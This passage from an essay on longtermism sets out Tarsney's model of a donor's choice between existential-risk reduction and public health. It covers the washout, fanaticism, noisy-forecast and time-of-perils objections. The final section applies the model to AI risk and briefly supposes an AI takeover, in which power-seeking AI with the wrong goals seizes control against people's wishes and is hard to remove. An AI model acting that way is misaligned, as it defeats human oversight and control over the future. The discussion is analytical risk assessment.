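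However, that reply gives no reason to expect the total to be positive. If vast suffering is the more likely of the two, saving civilization is very bad in expectation and the donor should reject the grant. Longtermism could still be true, since the choice would still depend on the far future. Friedman and colleagues point out that the danger of vast suffering can strengthen the case for work to prevent it.

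### The washout argument

People may also be unable to tell whether the distant effects of their actions are good or bad. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can be justified in believing that a present action will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now.

Schwitzgebel's Cluelessness Argument is that we can't justifiably guess which actions make good effects on that scale more likely. He illustrates this with two cases for conclusions that few people would accept. In one, humanity will destroy itself in 10,000 years and badly damage the biosphere. The Earth is worth X a year with humans, X/100 with only other species and X/200 after such a catastrophe. Over a billion years, the total is about 5 million X if humanity carries on, and 10 million X if it dies out peacefully now. In the other, a nuclear war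 has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but would frighten any survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. The war would then raise humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14%. Schwitzgebel endorses neither conclusion. He thinks such stories are easy to invent, and that we have no good way to weigh them against the story in which preventing extinction helps.

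He accepts that even a slight imbalance, such as 50.1% against 49.9%, would give longtermists a basis for their case because the stakes are so high. He therefore makes the stronger claim that, without adequate evidence, we should either assume that the distant future adds nothing to an action's expected value or accept that decision theory fails in such cases. Cancellation of this kind doesn't require the coincidence that Tarsney describes, because a person with no evidence either way could have balanced credences whatever the future holds. But one weak reason to think that survival is good would upset this balance, and someone who assigns precise probabilities, as Tarsney assumes people should, will rarely find that all the reasons cancel exactly. The argument is stronger for people who reject precise probabilities.

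The result also depends on when the ignorance begins. Schwitzgebel thinks people should stop giving weight to the future at some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, but doesn't say where. At r = 10⁻⁶, a cutoff at a billion years would make little difference, because 99% of the grant's value arrives within 5.6 million years. With the minimum credences for settlement and r, the grant reaches 1 V only if at least roughly the first 600,000 years count, so it would stay ahead of public health with a horizon of a million years but not with one of 10,000 years.

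According to the Negligibility Argument, an action may be more likely to do good than harm, but its chance of still mattering is negligible. If something has a 50% chance of undoing the action's effect each century, the chance that the effect lasts a billion years is below one in 10^1,000,000. This is the same problem that ENEs pose at the rate implied by Rees's estimate, and uncertainty about r weakens the argument in the same way. Schwitzgebel also considers a 1% chance that the danger eventually falls to 1% per million years, or an r of about 10⁻⁸. At that rate, an effect would have only a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years, yet in the cubic growth model about 1% of the grant's value, or 4.5 billion V, would come after the first billion years. Whether such a small chance is negligible depends on how much value has accumulated by then.

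According to the Infinite Washout Argument, any chance that an action has infinitely many good and bad effects makes its expected value undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. The argument applies to the public health grant too, so it is a problem for expected value in general. Tarsney avoids the problem by assuming that nothing after the last stars burn out makes a difference.

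### Fanaticism

Many people doubt that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff should decide a choice. Philosophers call the willingness to let it do so fanaticism. They call such choices Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is a reason to believe in God.

Tarsney proposes a rough measure of how Pascalian a choice is. He lists each option's possible payoffs from worst to best, removes the worst and best outcomes up to a probability μ at each end, and recalculates the expected values. μ* is the smallest μ that changes which option is best, and the measure is 1 − 2μ*. A value near 1 means the verdict depends on very unlikely extremes. Tarsney admits that the measure is also high for ordinary choices between nearly equal options, where a tiny change can reverse the ranking.

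With Tarsney's cautious figures, the grant has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of affecting whether civilization survives, and most of its value depends on further unlikely assumptions. The 47.4 V, for example, requires the grant to succeed and settlement and a low r to follow, which has a probability of 2 × 10⁻²⁰. He suggests that the grant's advantage could depend on a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. A more optimistic donor might put p at 10⁻⁷ and consider settlement, high speed, Dyson spheres and a very low r each more likely than not. The relevant probability could then be 10⁻⁸ or more.

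Friedman and colleagues expect most effective altruists to find the lower figure intolerable. They quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who doubts that longtermists are asking for $30 million to make the apocalypse 0.0001% less likely. His reasons are that nobody can reliably calculate numbers that low and that the money could probably achieve much more. Tarsney's p implies nearly two million times less risk reduction per dollar than Alexander's example.

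Much of the apparent fanaticism therefore comes from the deliberately low p. If p is 10⁻⁷, as Todd has it, the grant is worth 60 V in the steady state model even at r = 10⁻³, without any settlement or Dyson spheres. This result depends on no small probability except p itself. If the true p is near Todd's figure, using the lower one exaggerates how much longtermists must rely on tiny probabilities.

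Friedman and colleagues also object that Tarsney applies expected value selectively. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger claims to have supernatural powers and promises an astronomical amount of happiness in return for some money. If the promised amount is large enough, the promise has a higher expected value than settling the whole universe, however unlikely it is to be true. Someone who accepts this reasoning without limit has no reason to count Dyson spheres but ignore the stranger's promise.

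The simplest way to avoid relying on tiny probabilities is to ignore those below some threshold, as Bradley Monton defends doing in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). This explains why nobody has to pay the mugger, and why someone might reasonably refuse to give up saving 333 lives for a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of something greater. But the result depends on how people divide up their choices. With a threshold of 10⁻¹² and constant returns, a donor with $100 million should count the chance of preventing extinction, while a hundred donors with $1 million each should all ignore it. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023) that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism.

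Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his arguments starts with a guaranteed benefit and repeatedly lowers the probability very slightly in return for a vastly larger payoff. Each step looks like an improvement. If the probability falls by 1% each time, about 4,100 steps lead from certainty to 10⁻¹⁸. Anyone who prefers the original benefit to the final gamble must reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements ends in something better. But Beckstead and Thomas describe the problems that accepting every step ("recklessness") raises when payoffs can be unbounded or infinite, as in Pascal's wager.

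### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney's own proposal, in *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018), relies on stochastic dominance rather than a fixed threshold. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Considered in isolation, neither a sure gain of 1 V nor a small chance of a huge gain dominates the other, since the first is more likely to yield at least 1 V and the second is more likely to yield more.

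The comparison can change when people consider the total value of the world, most of which their choice doesn't affect. They are very uncertain about this background value. Suppose their uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp central peak and tails that fall exponentially, with a scale of b valons. A probability q of gaining G valons then dominates a sure gain of 1 V if

q × (1 − e^(−G/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/b).

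If b is much larger than both G and 1, this reduces to qG ≥ 1, the ordinary expected-value test. If G is much larger than b, it becomes approximately q ≥ 1/b, and no increase in the payoff can make up for a lower probability. With b at 10¹² V, for example, a 10⁻⁹ chance of 10¹⁰ V dominates the sure valon. A 10⁻¹⁴ chance of 10²⁰ V doesn't, although its expected value is 100,000 times the first gamble's.

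In this simplified case, a gamble with a probability of 10⁻⁸ needs a background scale of at least 10⁸ V, about 170 years of civilization at its present value. A probability of 10⁻¹⁸ needs at least 10¹⁸ V, or about 1.7 trillion years. The point at which a probability becomes too small therefore depends on how uncertain people are about the rest of the world. The approach applies most clearly to people who judge their options partly by the total value of the resulting world. Someone who cares only about the difference their choice makes can leave the background out.

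The latest version of the proposal is Tarsney's *Expected Value, to a Point*, published in *Noûs*. It requires people to choose stochastically dominant options. This usually means maximizing expected value, but people may choose otherwise when an option's advantage in expected value depends on very small probabilities. Tarsney considers a donor choosing between reducing existential risk and a more certain near-term benefit to public health. He thinks background uncertainty is probably great enough to require the donor to reduce existential risk, which has the higher expected value. He calls the case borderline, because other reasonable estimates of the probabilities would leave the donor free to choose public health.

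## Later challenges and the case of AI risk, 2021 to 2026

Tarsney models failing foresight as a series of events that erase the difference an action made. But foresight can also fail when the difference lasts, because an action today might affect the world in 10,000 years in ways that nobody alive now could predict. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models this problem instead.

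### Noisy forecasts

In Webb's model, a donor estimates an action's benefit for every future year. Each estimate is the true benefit plus a random error, and the variance of the error, f(t), grows with the time horizon t. Before making any estimates, the donor expects a benefit of zero, with variance σ². The donor should then multiply the estimate for year t by

1 / (1 + f(t)/σ²).

If the error has the same variance as the donor's prior beliefs, the donor halves the estimate. If the error's variance is far larger, the donor goes back to expecting roughly no benefit.

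Webb compares a bed-net programme that seems to produce 100 QALYs a year for 70 years with a longtermist project that seems to produce 50 QALYs a year from year 200 to year 1000. At face value, the longtermist project produces 40,000 QALYs and the bed nets 7,000. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to time and takes 100 years to reach σ², the discounted totals are about 6,500 QALYs for the longtermist project and 5,300 for the bed nets. If it takes ten years, the totals are about 790 and 2,080, so the bed nets do better. The totals are equal if it takes about 71 years.

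This discount is milder over very long periods than the one ENEs produce. If a project seems to produce a constant benefit forever, its discounted value is infinite unless the variance grows faster than linearly with time. If the benefit grew with the cube of time, as in the cubic growth model, the variance would have to grow faster than the fourth power of time. Any constant rate of ENEs above zero keeps the total finite.

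Webb considers Tarsney's approach better for states that tend to last. It may be hard to predict whether humanity will go extinct, but it is easy to predict that, once extinct, it will still be extinct a century later. Friedman and colleagues object that ENEs describe how often the world resets, whereas skeptics doubt how much people know. This objection is only partly right, because r can include a donor's ignorance about how long a difference will last, though not about whether a lasting difference will be good or bad.

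### The first 1,000 years

Friedman and colleagues also object that the model starts too late, because ENEs occur only after t = 0, which is 1,000 years away. Someone who doubts that the grant will make a difference even in a century therefore seems to have to concede from the outset that its effect will last 1,000 years.

The definition of p answers part of this objection, because p measures the change in the chance that humanity survives to t = 0. If the grant saved humanity in 2030 and a war destroyed it in 2500, the grant would add nothing to p. Any estimate of p must therefore account for whatever might cancel the grant's effect in the first 1,000 years.

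However, the objection counts against some of the higher estimates of p. Todd's figure of 10⁻⁷ concerns near-term extinction risk, and Tarsney says he ignores the difference in time frames when he uses it. If Rees's 50% risk per century continued for 1,000 years, humanity would have about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching t = 0, and the estimate would fall to about 10⁻¹⁰. At a risk of 10⁻⁴ a year, it would fall by only about 10%.

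Tarsney's own figure, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, doesn't need this correction, because he derives it from a judgement about survival over the whole period. But he then assumes that every hour of work has the same effect. Friedman and colleagues point out that people working 500 years from now would have to look only 500 years ahead. Work done now may therefore be less well informed than later work, which weakens Tarsney's argument that earlier work should achieve more.

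They also argue that the chance of deliberately bringing about an outcome should be lower than the chance of predicting it, and they suggest ten years as a plausible limit on how far ahead complex events can be predicted. Yet they accept that humanity has to survive the next ten years to survive the next 1,000. A donor who prevents extinction this decade helps people reach the year 3022 without forecasting anything else about that year.

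Some effects also fade without any outside event. Friedman and colleagues imagine someone who teaches political leaders how to defuse nuclear crises. The leaders retire, and their successors never learn the lessons. This limits how many wars the teaching can prevent, and so lowers p. But if the teaching has already prevented a war that would have killed everyone, humanity is still alive after the lessons are forgotten. Fading is a bigger problem when the target state is itself a policy or an institution.

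### Harmful grants and unforeseen possibilities

A grant intended to reduce existential risk could increase it. Research on new pathogens, the kind of project Tarsney uses as his example, could cause an outbreak if a pathogen escaped from the laboratory. Friedman and colleagues add that publicity about a danger might give someone the idea of causing it.

The model can represent such harm, because p is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative. Tarsney assumes that a donor would consider the grant only after judging p to be positive. That judgement may be harder than the tiny size of his p suggests. Suppose a grant will either lower or raise the risk by 10⁻⁷. For p to be 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the donor must put the chance of lowering it at 50.00001%. If the true chance is 49.9%, p is −2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the harm is 10,000 times as large as the benefit Tarsney assumes. Using a low estimate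 of p guards against overstating the size of the effect, but the donor could still be wrong about its direction. Assuming a lower r or more valuable settlements would then multiply the error.

Friedman and colleagues also worry about indirect harm. Many people reject killing one person to give that person's organs to several others, partly because it would destroy trust. Friedman and colleagues think that neglecting people who need help now because of uncertain calculations about the far future might also have bad effects that the calculations omit. This is a reason to include more consequences in the calculations, but it doesn't show which option those consequences favour.

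Recent work on unawareness raises the more general problem that people cannot assign probabilities to possibilities they have never thought of or cannot conceive of. Greaves and MacAskill compare present-day longtermists with people in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity without considering the value of bringing the scientific revolution forward. They suggest treating unawareness like other uncertainty, for instance by adding a catch-all possibility to the calculation. Critics reply that nobody has a principled way to decide how good or bad the catch-all is.

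Tarsney leaves unawareness for later work. His r can include catastrophes nobody has imagined, since a donor can estimate how often they happen without knowing what they are. Unforeseen consequences of the grant are harder to include, because they could make p or the value of survival negative.

### Will the danger pass?

Tarsney keeps r constant for simplicity and caution, but he also doubts that risk will fall very far. Settling space would give little protection against engineered pathogens, nuclear war or artificial superintelligence, which are arguably more dangerous than the natural disasters it would protect against. A century ago, people could hardly have imagined most of the existential risks that worry people today, and new technology may create others. If the present is unusually dangerous, he thinks this period will probably be mostly over by t = 0, which makes a roughly constant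 rate plausible from then on.

Many longtermists think existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the present period. Bernard (2023) examines this "time of perils" hypothesis in *Charting the precipice*, written for the research organization Rethink Priorities. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that the case for reducing existential risk relies on something like this hypothesis. High risk on its own tends to weaken the case, because people who survive one catastrophe will probably soon die in another. The future is long enough to be overwhelmingly important only if the danger later becomes very low and stays there, which Thorstad thinks probably won't happen.

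This argument affects Tarsney's expected values less than it might seem, because even a very small credence in a low r keeps the grant ahead of public health. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is probably false can easily have that much credence in it, but the grant's advantage then depends on tiny probabilities.

*How bad would human extinction be?* (Muñoz Morán 2023) and the accompanying technical report, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, let both risk and value change over time. In one example, the risk of extinction is 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for the first five years lowers the chance of extinction in those years by about half a percentage point. Because the expected future is about 5,100 years long, that reduction is worth 28.6 years of the world at its present value. If the risk instead stayed at 0.22% a year,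 the expected future would be only about 450 years, and the same action would be worth about 2.5 years.

Muñoz Morán also compares 20 combinations of risk and value. The results below are for an action that reduces the yearly risk by 0.01% of its level for five years, and they are measured in years of the world's present value.

| How risk changes | Constant value | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
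| Falls gradually | 0.0005 | 0.56 |
| One time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 |

If value is constant, the action is about 18 times as valuable under a time of perils as under constant risk. If value grows cubically, it is about 160,000 times as valuable, because most of the growth comes after the danger has passed. A second dangerous period reduces the value by only about a fifth. Tarsney's two models show the same contrast.

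Muñoz Morán uses "persistence" to mean how long a risk reduction lasts, whereas Tarsney uses it to mean how long the world stays in the target state. A risk reduction that lasts five years can make a difference for millions of years if it prevents extinction. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else would probably have done something similar later.

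*Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025) summarizes another of Thorstad's objections, that future populations may not grow to the limit of their resources. Birth rates have fallen below replacement as countries have become richer. In Tarsney's model, smaller populations would reduce the value of each settled star. In the discussion of Mathers, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility is unlikely to last, since natural selection favours people who have more children, and that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds.

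In the same discussion, the economist Philip Trammell defended longtermism with the example of asteroid monitoring, which Greaves and MacAskill had used. He argued that if donating to it does more good in the long run than the best near-term charity does now, donors always have at least one good longtermist option. Others replied that this does little to support what most longtermists do, because asteroids are unusually predictable and watching them doesn't change their paths. Trammell said he was not defending work on AI risk, which needs its own estimates.

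### Applying the model to AI

In Tarsney's worked example, S requires only that some intelligent civilization exists. This doesn't fit an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against people's wishes. If AI systems killed everyone and then built their own civilization, S could still be true, and preventing the takeover would add nothing to p. To apply the model, a donor has to redefine S as a good outcome, such as a flourishing civilization that people would endorse. Not-S then includes both extinction and a bad future run by AI.

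The value terms change too, becoming the difference in value between the good outcome and whatever would replace it. If a civilization run by AI were half as valuable as the good outcome, preventing it would be worth half as much as preventing an empty universe. If it contained more suffering than happiness, preventing it would be worth more than preventing an empty universe. r becomes the rate at which good outcomes turn bad plus the rate at which bad ones turn good.

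Tarsney suggests that efforts to reform institutions or change social values may face more frequent exogenous nullifying events (ENEs) than efforts to prevent extinction, because people can undo such reforms or achieve them later anyway. A good outcome from AI depends partly on institutions and values, so its rate of ENEs, r, could be much higher than the rate for extinction. But advanced AI could also cause lock-in, making institutions or values almost impossible to change, and the initial outcome would then matter for much longer.

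Friedman and colleagues make four points about AI, all of which tend to strengthen the longtermist case. First, they expect a superintelligent AI that seeks power and has the wrong goals to be very hard to remove, so a world under its control would rarely recover. They also expect a civilization with aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, to suffer fewer catastrophes. Both claims have to be true for r to be low. If bad outcomes last forever but good ones collapse after 1,000 years on average, r is still 10⁻³ a year.

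They also think p should be higher for AI, since many forecasters expect human-level AI this century. An all-out effort might raise the chance of survival by more than the one percentage point Tarsney assumes, but a rise to ten percentage points would increase p only tenfold. The timing of the danger could matter more, because if all the useful work had to happen within 20 years instead of 1,000, a grant for 20,000 hours would fund 50 times as large a share of it. Together, these changes would raise p from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹¹, before any allowance for later risks. That is still one ten-thousandth of Todd's figure. AI safety research could also do harm, for example by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner.

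Finally, alignment may be a matter of degree. If slightly better alignment makes the future slightly better, a donor doesn't have to rely on a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that alignment research might improve people's lives as well as their chances of survival, and uses a single all-or-nothing target only for simplicity. A small but likely improvement can have the same expected value as a small chance of a large one, and relying on it doesn't invite the charge of fanaticism. However, the improvement still has to last, and later generations may find it easier to reverse than extinction. It is also unclear whether $1 million would be likely to produce even a small improvement. If human control over AI systems is all-or-nothing, a slightly better alignment method may make no difference.

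### A worked example

None of these authors gives the following calculation, which combines Todd's estimate with an allowance for the first 1,000 years. Suppose $1 million reduces near-term catastrophic risk from AI by 10⁻⁷, and ENEs occur at the same rate r from today onwards. The chance that the difference lasts until t = 0 is e^(−1000r), so p is 10⁻⁷ × e^(−1000r). In the steady state model, with 6 × 10⁵ V at stake each year, the far-future benefit is

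0.06 × e^(−1000r) / r valons.

The formula leaves out the benefits the grant would produce in the first 1,000 years. If the same value is at stake in those years, those benefits come to 0.06 × (1 − e^(−1000r))/r valons.

| ENEs per year (r) | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Far-future benefit | Benefit in the first 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0045% | 0.0003 V | 6 V |
| 6.9 × 10⁻³ (Rees) | 0.1% | 0.009 V | 8.7 V |
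| 3 × 10⁻³ | 5% | 1 V | 19 V |
| 10⁻³ | 37% | 22 V | 38 V |
| 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 543 V | 57 V |

The far-future benefit exceeds the public health benchmark only if r is below about 0.003 a year, or 26% per century. Without the allowance for the first 1,000 years, the threshold would be 0.06. Including space settlement, with Tarsney's figures, raises the threshold only to about 0.0034, because an ENE would usually occur before settlers had reached many stars.

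A time of perils would matter far more. The far-future benefit would be about 2.9 V if the risk stayed at 20% per century indefinitely, but about 6,400 V if the risk fell to 10⁻⁶ a year at t = 0.

If r is above about 0.0007, most of the total benefit arrives in the first 1,000 years. The grant could then be an excellent choice without supporting longtermism, because its effects on the far future would not be the main reason to make it.

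The benefit to people alive today might even be enough to justify the grant. Friedman and colleagues consider 7 billion people with an average of about 40 years left to live, which makes 280 billion QALYs, although they give 28 billion by mistake. Reducing the risk of everyone's death by 10⁻⁷ is therefore worth 28,000 QALYs, or 2.8 V, without counting anyone born later. On this basis, the grant would match public health if it reduced the risk by one in 28 million. An AI takeover that left most people alive would put fewer of these years at stake. With Tarsney's p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the benefit to people alive today would be less than a millionth of a valon, so this justification requires a much larger reduction in risk than his cautious estimate.
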